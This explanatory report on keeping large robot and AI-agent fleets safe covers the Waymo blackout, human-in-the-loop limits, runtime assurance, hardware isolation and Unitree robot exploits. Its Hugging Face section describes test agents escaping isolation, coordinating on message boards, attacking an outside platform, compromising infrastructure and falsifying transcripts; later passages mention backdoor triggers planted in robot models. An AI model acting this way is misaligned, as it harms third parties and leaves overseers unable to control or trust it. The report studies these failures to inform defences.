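A queue like this can also make itself longer. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also speculates that poor handling of excess requests may have caused longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone would explain.

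People outside the company had to wait as well. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city admits that its records are incomplete and that it can't always separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

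Waymo has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for less help. This should shorten the queue, but it gives the cars another shared input. If somebody marked a region wrongly, every car in it could act on the same mistake.

The city and Waymo disagree about what the state should do. SFMTA wants operators to test emergency plans with public agencies and expand those plans as their fleets grow, because "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed attention in that proceeding. The city has the better argument on scale, since by Waymo's account a procedure that had worked in smaller outages failed in a large one. A state law requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds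 from July 2026, according to KQED. That would shorten the wait on the phone but might not get the cars moving.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

An obvious remedy is to require a person's approval before a fleet does anything serious. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, and this idea was among those that emerged. Armed forces often promise something similar when they say a human will remain "in the loop".

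Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks this promise offers too little protection. He argues in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* that it is probably too late by the time a decision reaches the human operator. The operator also tends to know only what the machine reports. If an AI system labels construction workers carrying pipes as insurgents with rocket launchers, the person who approves the attack sees insurgents on the screen and has no other source of information to check the label against.

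Danzig considers error as important as malevolence, and the article describes three fatal accidents that show how people and machines can fail together. In 2003 a Patriot missile battery in Iraq misidentified a British jet as hostile, its operator did not override the decision to fire in time, and both crew members died. The US Army then took its Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and a US Navy pilot was killed. On Air France 447, a minor sensor fault made the autopilot hand control to a junior pilot, who stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board.

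The operator of a fleet also has to choose between acting quickly and reviewing each robot's action carefully. If the imaginary fleet's 20 supervisors spend two minutes on each robot's proposed action, approving all 10,000 actions takes about 17 hours. One supervisor could instead review a single order for the whole fleet in two minutes, but that averages 0.012 seconds of human attention per robot.

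Changing part of a coordinated plan can be difficult. Danzig's example is the start of the First World War, when the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France. His generals refused because the mobilisation plans were so interwoven that changing them would have thrown the army into chaos. A supervisor who halts half of a fleet in the middle of a joint task could face a similar problem, for example if the robots are carrying heavy loads together.

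Human approval can still help. The Patriot operator might have saved the British crew with more time and a separate way to identify the aircraft. Danzig concludes that designers should build safeguards into the machine from the start and not depend on a person to catch every mistake.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, the agents organised themselves on a large scale without its permission and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were only software, so the attack is evidence about how groups of controllers might behave, but not about how robots would move.

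Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. On July 8 one of these agents posted a request for help on what became a shared message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

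The agents divided the work among themselves. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. It often assigned agents to recruit others that were near the end of their computing budgets, persuading them to run experiments that could ruin their own results. During the attack, agents specialised in separate "lanes" and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, though they sometimes came into conflict.

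Messages don't explain all of the coordination. The agent that started the main board had no information about a separate one that others had begun about five hours earlier. OpenAI had erased an older board on July 6, before it restarted the tests, but agents launched on July 7 were communicating within a day. Similar models with similar tasks kept producing the same idea, so erasing one board did not remove the behaviour.

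The agents also shared a mistake. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, because they expected it to check whether they had used the permitted method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and could have just submitted them. A wrong belief that spreads through a fleet can make many machines fail together, a common-cause failure, even if each one is in perfect working order.

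OpenAI had some warning before the attack. On July 4, heavy agent activity caused an outage in one of its internal systems. The company investigated, paused some tests and restarted them on July 7, the day before the new boards appeared. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems on July 13. OpenAI says that agents also compromised parts of its own infrastructure between July 13 and July 19, and that it copied the main board's contents on July 20. METR did not assess how soon OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of METR's work.

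METR lists several limits on its findings. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted in the text. The investigators had six days on site and could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

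There was also too much material for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the participants, and METR can't rule out that they misled it. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, though the only falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. The number of messages is therefore more certain than the conclusions about the agents' motives, which depend more on how the AI analysts interpreted long transcripts.

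If robots organised themselves in this way, 700 of them walking towards a building would be far easier to notice than 700 programs connecting to a server.

### Where coordination helps the supervisor

Agents that cooperate through messages leave records. The main board contained about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of larger files. METR used these and about 1,300 transcripts to trace who had assigned work to whom, but it did so after the attack and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. Records can help stop an attack only if someone examines them while it is under way. Identical robots that react alike without communicating would leave no messages to examine.

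Members of a group may also refuse to join in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part, so refusals did little to restrain the group.

Refusal may be a weaker safeguard in a fleet of identical robots than in a human army. If each of 10,000 soldiers independently had a 1% chance of refusing an order, the chance that nobody refused would be less than 1 in 10^43. Real soldiers influence each other, so their decisions aren't fully independent. But copies of one model in the same situation might all obey or all refuse, in which case the chance that nobody refused could be as high as 99%. The same uniformity helps if the makers can train the model to reliably refuse a certain kind of order, because the whole fleet will then refuse it.

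Central control gives outsiders someone who can order the whole fleet to stop. During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately. "They complied," he said, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. One phone call could not have cleared hundreds of independent taxi drivers from the streets. But the order did not clear the streets at once. SFMTA received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

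The agents that attacked Hugging Face had several coordinators instead of one commander. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. METR doesn't know what stopped them, and the attack had also produced little that helped the agents with their tasks, so it is unclear whether removing only the coordinators would have stopped the attack or whether other agents would have taken their place.

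## What can be guaranteed without predicting what the robots will do?

A designer can limit what a machine is able to do without knowing what it will do. Lifts have a brake that grips the guide rails when the car moves too fast, and it works whether a cable has snapped or the motor has failed. Applied to robots, this idea gives an argument that some protection can come before the fleet does:

1. Designers need not foresee a robot's behaviour if they bound its physical effects so tightly that anything it can still do is acceptable.
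2. Simple devices can enforce some of these bounds whatever the controller decides.
3. Engineers can build and check simple devices before a large fleet exists.
4. People can therefore design some protection in advance.

Most engineers would agree that they can check a simple device in advance. It is less clear whether limits on physical effects cover the dangers that matter, or whether simple devices can enforce those limits on thousands of robots at once.

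### Bounding effects instead of behaviour

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) makes the argument exact for software agents. Moon and Varshney model their approach on nuclear reactors whose control rods drop by gravity when active control is lost. Their proof treats the AI as a black box that may choose any action from a fixed set, in any order, and shows that the ordinary software between the AI and the outside world lets through only permitted effects. They carried out the proof for PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. The guarantee holds however clever or hostile the AI is, because the proof covers every action it could choose.

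The guarantee depends on every effect passing through the checked software, so it doesn't cover a flaw in the operating system underneath. It also covers only rules about actions and their immediate results, so it can't ensure that the AI tells the truth.

Both restrictions matter more for robots. A robot in the imaginary fleet carries at most 140 joules of kinetic energy, but it can strike a match or open a gas valve with little force and release far more energy stored elsewhere. A limit on force therefore protects people well against collisions but hardly at all against arson. It also doesn't stop a robot that talks from sending someone the wrong way. Limiting a quantity such as force makes prediction unnecessary only for harms that depend on that quantity. To prevent fires, designers would have to limit what the robots can reach or hold.

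### A simple fallback for a complex controller

Engineers use the term runtime assurance for checking a machine's commands while it operates. A well-known version is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It works in a loop:

1. The main controller, which nobody has to trust, proposes a command.
2. A monitor reads the robot's position and speed and works out where the command would take it by the end of the next control cycle.
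3. The monitor checks whether a fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, could still keep the robot safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over immediately, for example by braking.
5. The main controller regains control once the robot is safe by a comfortable margin.

The switching rule has to look ahead because a moving robot can't stop instantly. If the monitor waited until the robot crossed a limit, the fallback would start too late.

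Engineers have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch, but not the main controller, so the guarantee still holds after an update that replaces the AI model. These parts can be very small. A monitor that reads one distance and one speed, each as a 16-bit number, has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs. A computer checking a million inputs a second would test them all in about 72 minutes, so the undecidability results for arbitrary programs don't prevent engineers from verifying a monitor like this.

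Simplex needs a safe fallback. A robot crossing an empty warehouse can brake, but one carrying a patient down a staircase may have no simple action that is safe.

### Where the robot has to brake

The monitor's rule for a boundary, such as the edge of a platform, follows from the robot's stopping distance. This distance is v²/(2a), where v is the robot's speed and a is the rate at which it can brake. At 2 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If it starts to brake any closer to the edge, it goes over.

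A control barrier function turns this into a condition that a computer can check continuously. Let d be the distance to the edge, and let h = d − v²/(2a) be the distance the robot has to spare. The robot can still stop in time as long as h is not negative. The control barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. It means that the robot may use up its spare distance only at a rate proportional to what is left. If h starts at h₀, it is never less than h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it can't fall below zero. With α = 1 per second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second has to act as follows:

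| Distance to the edge | Spare distance, h | Braking the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | none |
| 2 m | 1 m | at least 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | the full 2 m/s² |

The robot therefore slows gently from 3 metres instead of braking hard at the last moment. A larger α lets it keep its speed for longer, so with α = 10 it doesn't have to brake until it is 1.2 metres away.

A safety filter built on this condition changes the controller's command as little as possible, whereas Simplex hands control to the fallback. Either way, the guarantee depends on correct physical assumptions, such as the robot's reaction time and braking. If the electronics take a tenth of a second to react, the robot needs another 20 cm to stop. If a wet floor halves its braking, it needs 2 metres instead of 1.

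### A veto that the controller can't ignore

A limit is useful only if the controller cannot bypass the device that enforces it. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on two simulated drones and a simulated ground vehicle, all running real autopilot software. Each vehicle had a safety board that vetoed commands if an obstacle was too close, the vehicle tilted too far or its battery ran low. The researchers then tampered with the program that passes commands to the autopilot, and the altered program ignored every veto and flew a drone towards a building.

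In one version, the same program was supposed to carry out the vetoes, and the drone hit the building at about 5 metres per second in all ten runs. In the other, an independent gate between the program and the autopilot passed on only the commands that the board had approved, and the drone stopped about 6 metres short in all ten runs. Ten runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 28% with the gate, but the contrast with ten crashes leaves little doubt that the gate made the difference. Because everything ran on one computer, the test doesn't show whether a physically separate board would survive an attack on the whole machine.

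The boards did not stop the vehicles from pursuing a false mission. When the researchers fed in forged sensor readings of a target that didn't exist, the planning software treated them as real every time. The mission went ahead in all ten runs in which a script standing in for the human supervisor approved it, and in none of the ten in which the script refused. The boards were built only to limit how close a drone came to a wall, and they would still have done that during the false mission.

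### Ten thousand gentle robots in the doorways

Even a perfect gate on every robot would not limit everything the fleet can do. If a standing robot is half a metre wide, four of them fill a 2-metre doorway, so the imaginary fleet could block 2,500 such doorways. No robot would break a limit on speed, force or energy, because all of them would be standing still.

For quantities that add up, a limit on each robot also limits the fleet. If no robot exceeds 140 joules, 10,000 robots together can't exceed 1.4 million joules. But whether people can leave a building depends on how the robots are arranged, so it can't be determined by adding up the limits on each robot.

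Limiting where robots may stand does not guarantee that exits stay open. If no robot may stand within 2 metres of an exit, the robots can stand shoulder to shoulder just outside that zone. The semicircle around a door in a flat wall is 6.3 metres long and takes 13 robots to fill, so the fleet could still close off about 770 exits.

A limit on numbers would keep exits from being blocked, for instance no more than three robots within 5 metres of any exit. To obey it, a robot has to know how many others are there as well as its own position and speed, so the robots or the building must share information. A transmitter at the exit could hold three permits and lend them to robots that need to come near. A robot that received no permit would stay away, so a lost message would cause a delay rather than a blockage. Railways long used a similar method on single tracks, where a driver could enter a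 stretch only with the one token for it.

This shows a limit of the argument from bounded effects. The designer of the permits doesn't have to predict what the robots will do, but does have to think of places such as exits, bridges, hospital corridors and the space around a person whom the robots might surround.

### Late information and standstills

Shared information also has to arrive in time. Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulated 25, 50 and 100 drones passing through a gap 2.31 metres wide. Each drone had a safety filter that tried to keep it at least 70 cm from its neighbours, and the researchers counted a collision at 30 cm. The drones took turns on one radio channel to measure where the others were. At 5 milliseconds per turn, 100 drones needed half a second for a full round, so some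 of their information was half a second old.

With up-to-date information, no drones collided, even when the measurements were inaccurate. When a round took a quarter of a second, 7% of the drones collided in the swarm of 25, 48% in the swarm of 50 and 95% in the swarm of 100. The simulated drones kept flying after colliding, so the higher percentages probably overstate how many a real swarm would lose. The filters were the same throughout, and they failed because they kept the drones a safe distance from places their neighbours had already left.

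If the imaginary fleet shared one such channel, a round would take 50 seconds, in which a robot can walk 100 metres. Splitting the channel by area would help, because each robot needs to track only those nearby. Two robots walking towards each other at 2 metres per second each use up a 40 cm margin in 0.1 seconds. That is enough time for 20 turns, so by this estimate roughly 20 robots could share a channel. Cameras would reduce the need for radio where nothing blocked the view.

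Mikołajczyk and colleagues also had the drones estimate where each neighbour had moved since its last turn. With rounds of half a second, this cut the share of drones that collided in the swarm of 100 from all of them to 9%, though the drones got through the gap about a quarter more slowly. The filter therefore needed some prediction, but only of movement over a fraction of a second.

Robots that each follow a safe rule can also block one another. If four robots reach a crossroads together and each gives way to the one on its right, all four wait forever. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines a deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, the safe commands keep it stopped, and no robot has cleared the danger area. Mikołajczyk and colleagues saw something similar when they put a pillar behind the gap. In swarms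 of 50, 36% of the drones never reached their goal when they had exact information, compared with 8% when their measurements were inaccurate. They suggest that the small errors broke symmetrical standoffs.

Designers can break ties, for example by letting the robot with the lowest serial number go first, but then the robots have to know each other's numbers. A deadlock in an empty warehouse only wastes time, but one in front of a fire exit blocks the way out, even if every robot obeys its own limits.

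Such tests are still small compared with the hypothetical fleet. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) adds some evidence from physical robots, but its largest simulations had 30 robots.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the meaning of harm

Limits on speed and place leave so much out that one might try to rule out harm itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may be absolute or put an upper limit on the probability of failure. In the braking rule, a very small example, the world model is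 that the robot can brake at 2 m/s², the specification is that it must not cross the edge, and the proof is a few lines of algebra.

For larger tasks, the world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world but leaves them unstated. They add that if an AI could carry out elaborate dangerous plans, that would show accurate models are possible. This last reply is weaker because people might be unable to read or check the AI's model. It also doesn't apply to accidents, which don't require elaborate plans.

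Uncertainty in the model weakens the guarantee quickly. In a simple case, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven property holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a single robot is only about 70% over the 360,000 decisions it makes on one battery charge. To be 99% sure that no robot in the fleet breaks the rule during one charge, the model could be wrong no more than about once in 360 billion decisions. These figures are for the worst case, in which every model error leads to a violation.

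Writing the specification is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every situation. Avoiding collisions is the kind of limited property they place at level 3, and engineers often write such rules. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A robot that pulls a child out of the road by the arm may bruise the child. A rule against bruising people would forbid the rescue, and a rule with an exception for rescues would have to define what counts as one.

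They suggest replacing vague terms with measurable proxies where possible. One such proxy is a limit on speed near people, which is easy to check because it covers only speed, but misses the blocked exits for the same reason. The objection about harm therefore rules out a promise that robots will never hurt anybody, but not narrower promises about speed or distance.

Dalrymple also directed a programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally planned, in early 2024, to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a phase that would have trained specialised AI for this because general-purpose models had improved so fast that he expected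 them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme also widened its aim from controlling physical systems to verifying software, hardware and much else.

By May 2026, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme, which Ammann now directs, had moved £18 million to verification tools and chosen cybersecurity as its first application, because AI had progressed quickly and agreement looked unlikely. The change is therefore not evidence that the mathematics failed, but robots are no longer the main test case for the programme, which ends in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration, a formally verified firewall, would make a fleet harder to hijack but would not limit what the robots do.

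### When safeguards cause accidents

Each of these safeguards can also go wrong. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, in which each event triggers the next so fast that there is little time or slack to intervene. Adding safeguards to such a system adds parts and connections, which can cause new accidents.

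On the night of July 1, 2002, for example, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells each crew to climb or descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

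Either safeguard would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had relied on it alone. The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given the pilots, because the device did not transmit them to the ground.

The simulated vehicles of Borghoff and colleagues had similar problems. In one early version, the safety boards and the sensors used different clocks, so every sensor reading looked out of date. The boards vetoed every command and froze the whole fleet. In another, two drones collided while their safety boards were active. The mission software had kept reassigning a target until both drones were chasing it, and each drone's distance sensor pointed only straight ahead, so it missed the other drone approaching from a different direction. The boards didn't cause this crash, but they failed in a situation their designers had not considered.

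Perrow's critics can reply that designers could loosen the coupling by slowing the robots down. Suppose two robots approach each other from 10 metres apart at 2 metres per second each. If they need 2 metres between them to stop, they must brake within 2 seconds. At half a metre per second each, they would also need less room to stop, so they would have almost 10 seconds. That might be enough time to deal with a fault that nobody could correct in 2.

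Designers can also prevent safeguards from contradicting each other. After Überlingen, international rules explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. In the drone simulation, the boards let any sensor check block a command, but no check can order the vehicle to climb, turn or speed up. Such checks can't send a robot in opposite directions, though they can stop it unnecessarily.

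However, a wider safety margin can cause more collisions where space is tight. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues increased their drones' target spacing from 70 to 90 cm, the share of a 50-drone swarm that collided rose from 48% to 72%. The drones crowded at the gap had no room for the wider spacing, so the filters had to relax their limits more often, and they did so where the drones were most crowded. An operator who wants more space between robots in a narrow place has to send fewer of them there.

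Perrow's argument is thus a reason to prefer a few simple limits over many clever ones that interact. It also applies to the simple limits if all 10,000 robots carry identical safety controllers, since one wrong setting would then cause the same failure in every robot (a common-cause failure).

### What limits on capability would cost

The simplest safeguard is to build a robot that can't do much damage. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting a robot's speed, range of motion and torque (the turning force of its joints) where the task allows. Gardening robots could move slowly, and robots that care for elderly people could have a weak grip. The researchers also borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity. They say a robot should have only the sensors, joints and computing power its task requires, and regulators should demand a reason for anything more.

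Speed limits are effective because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. If the imaginary fleet's top speed fell from 2 metres per second to 0.5, each robot's maximum kinetic energy would fall from 140 joules to about 9. But if a robot spends half its working time walking and half handling things, walking at a quarter of the speed makes each job take two and a half times as long. The owner would then need 25,000 robots to do the work of 10,000. The larger fleet would have less kinetic energy in total but could block two and a half times as many exits, so limits that make each robot safer can make the group harder to manage.

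Limits on force have a different drawback, which is that they can prevent a robot from doing useful work. Lifting a 70 kg patient takes about 690 newtons, which is enough to hurt somebody. A weaker robot would be safer but couldn't lift the patient. Vermeer and colleagues recognise that the capabilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. They think few, if any, broad restrictions would avoid an economic cost, and they usually prefer to fit the limits to the setting. This approach suits general-purpose humanoids badly, because their selling point is that the buyer doesn't have to choose the task in advance.

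Software can also limit what robots do. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) lets a language model write plans for a simulated robot swarm, but a separate program rejects any plan that contains an action outside an approved list. When the model had no examples to copy, none of its plans passed this check before extra training, and 72% passed afterward. Majeed and Majid say the check doesn't prove the robots will behave safely. One of their test tasks was to form a line, which is harmless in an open field but dangerous if it blocks an exit. An approved list is also easier to change than a weak motor, since an attacker who controls software updates might add actions to it.

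Vermeer and colleagues expect outright bans on certain capabilities to be difficult to enforce. Governments and makers would first have to agree that a ban's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Malicious makers could then ignore the ban, and lawful ones could follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Inspectors might also struggle to check so many machines. Vermeer and colleagues would still ban selling armed, generally capable robots run by AGI for any civilian use.

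Armed forces would have less use for most of these limits, because a weapon that can't injure anybody has no military value. The limits that remain for armed robots are mainly on where they can operate, for how long, and with how much ammunition. For example, if each of 10,000 robots carried 30 rounds and nobody could resupply them, the fleet could fire at most 300,000 rounds, whatever commands its controller sent.

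## How far can hardware isolation protect a fleet?

When Borghoff and colleagues altered the program that was supposed to carry out their drones' vetoes, the safety boards became useless. Hardware isolation prevents such tampering by physically separating one component, robot or network from another, so that the first can't reach the second whatever its software does. An intruder who rewrites the software on a robot's main computer can erase a speed limit stored there, but not one stored on a separate chip with no connection to that computer.

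Designers can isolate a fleet in six layers, from the motor outward. Each layer helps against some of the four routes to danger but does little against others.

| Layer | Accident | Hijacking | AI with its own aims | Misuse by the rightful operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller with its own sensors and power relay | yes, for harms it can measure | yes, for the same harms | yes, for the same harms | only if the operator can't easily change its limits |
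| Startup that accepts only signed software | catches corrupted files | blocks altered software | stops it from rewriting its own software | no |
| Updates by wire only | prevents changes in the middle of a task | can slow a malicious update | can slow the spread of a new model | no |
| Restricted radio reception | no | blocks outsiders' commands | hinders contact with other machines | no |
| Limited onboard computing | no | leaves the hijacker a less capable robot | keeps large models off the robot | no |
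| Separate networks | contains faults that spread by message | limits how many robots one theft reaches | hinders coordination | only if different people control the groups |

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine massively overdosed patients, causing deaths and serious injuries. It had no hardware interlocks, which are circuits or mechanical parts that physically block a dangerous action. According to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), it relied on the controlling computer alone for safety.

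The Therac-20, an older model, contained the same software error that was implicated in the deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences. Interlocks can hide software faults, because people easily overlook a fault that hurts nobody. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that extensive past use shows reused software is safe. Their warning also applies to a robot maker that moves a well-tested controller from a slow robot to a faster one.

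Fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe. Leveson and Turner conclude that complex software always has another bug, so the whole system has to remain safe despite software errors. But they also caution against blaming an accident on a single cause. Users found the problems, and the manufacturer was slow to respond. The case is good evidence that removing interlocks is dangerous, but it doesn't show that interlocks alone are enough.

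Engineers did not fully return to independent hardware after the Therac-25 accidents. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An inspector who finds a safety chip in a robot should therefore check whether the main computer can change the chip's settings.

### Inside the robot

A safety controller needs its own sensors, because a faulty or hijacked main computer could report a speed of 1 metre per second when the robot is moving at 2. It also needs a relay, a switch in the power line to the motors. The relay stays closed only while the safety controller supplies it with current, so the motors also lose power if a wire breaks or the controller fails. The safety controller could also run the monitor and fallback used in runtime assurance.

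Hardware isolation works regardless of who gave a dangerous command or why, so it is the only layer that helps directly against all four routes. It can't prevent a harm that its sensors don't measure, such as a blocked doorway. An operator who owns the robots can also open them up and change the limits. But if that means replacing a chip, and each replacement takes 15 minutes, converting the imaginary fleet of 10,000 robots would take 2,500 hours of work, while a software setting could be changed on all of them in minutes.

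The next layer checks the software each time the robot starts:

1. The maker calculates a short fingerprint of the approved software and signs it with a secret key.
2. A chip in the robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.
3. At startup, the chip calculates the fingerprint of the software it finds and compares it with the signed one.
4. If the two differ, or the signature is false, the robot doesn't start.

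Signature checking stops an intruder from permanently installing altered software without the secret key. It doesn't stop an attack on software that is already running, and a signature shows who approved the software but not how it behaves. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots run by foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. In several experiments, researchers planted hidden behaviour in a robot's model during training, and the robot performed normally until a trigger appeared. A maker that didn't know about the trigger would sign the model, and every robot would accept it. These attacks usually required control over training, so the threat comes more from insiders and suppliers than from strangers.

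### The security record of commercial robots

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let a nearby attacker take complete control of four Unitree models, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), a compromised robot could take over others within radio range without human help. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped responding in July. After the disclosure, it said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

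One flaw affected four Unitree robot models because they shared software. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that all Unitree models use firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) derived from the same codebase. Another entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), describes a flaw in the protection meant to reject altered software. An unauthorised person could change a firmware update and the robot would still trust it. As of February 2026, this flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products, although nobody had publicly documented a way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge.

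A third disclosure followed in August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme spent about three months studying the G1 and gained full control of it without connecting a cable. Laflamme warned that an intruder could disable the robot's collision detection and other safety checks, the kind of tampering a separate safety controller is meant to prevent. Unitree responded better this time, fixing part of the problem within about two months and paying a $5,000 reward, but the flaws in the robot's firmware will take longer to fix.

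Laflamme's attack could also spread from one robot to another, but he tested this on only two robots in one room. The first robot could infect at most one other, so the test could not show whether the branching ratio would exceed 1 in a crowded warehouse.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. These disclosures therefore don't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than other makers', since more expensive robots may have similar flaws that outsiders haven't looked for. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to connect the robots only to isolated networks and to switch off their short-range radio, but added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

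The survey by Gong and colleagues suggests that the problem extends beyond one maker's code. In one experiment, researchers compromised a single robot in a team controlled by language models, and the team then took coordinated unsafe actions. Other researchers found that a robot could refuse a harmful request in words and still carry it out. Defences usually protect only one part of the system. For example, a monitor might block a dangerous movement but leave the altered model in place, so the robot could attempt something similar in its next task. The studies use different tests, often in simulation, so their attack success rates are hard to compare and don't show how often attacks would work on robots in ordinary use.

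### RAND's proposals for updates and radio

Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots could receive software only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. They expect this to ensure regular updates, prevent glitches in the middle of a task and make it harder for an outsider to insert malicious code.

The benefit of isolation depends on what the charging station is connected to. Robots in the imaginary fleet need charging after two hours of use. If every station downloads updates from the maker's server, a bad update would reach all the working robots within about two hours, even though they receive it by wire. If one technician carried each update to 100 sites and spent an hour at each, the rollout would take 100 hours, which would leave time to notice a fault at the first sites and halt it. But an urgent security fix would take just as long, and the last site would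 remain vulnerable until the technician reached it and installed the fix. Ten technicians could cut the rollout to ten hours.

Delivering updates by wire would not have prevented the Unitree takeovers of 2025 and August 2026, because neither required the official update channel. Vermeer and colleagues propose a more relevant restriction, which would ban mobile robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, such as an encrypted channel for human controllers. If this restriction were built into the radio hardware, a robot could discard unauthorised messages before they reached its main computer.

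However, Vermeer and colleagues also want robots to receive signals that tell them to keep away from a place or shut down safely. Each receiver gives attackers another way to reach the robot, but designers can restrict what it accepts. If it recognises only 16 commands, each command needs four bits plus a code to prove who sent it, and none can carry new software. Someone with a stolen keep-away transmitter could still drive guard robots away from a gate, but couldn't use it to reprogram them.

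Even a perfect filter on radio reception lets through the authorised operator's commands, so it does not protect against misuse by that operator or against an AI on the operator's server.

### Small computers and the ban on general AI

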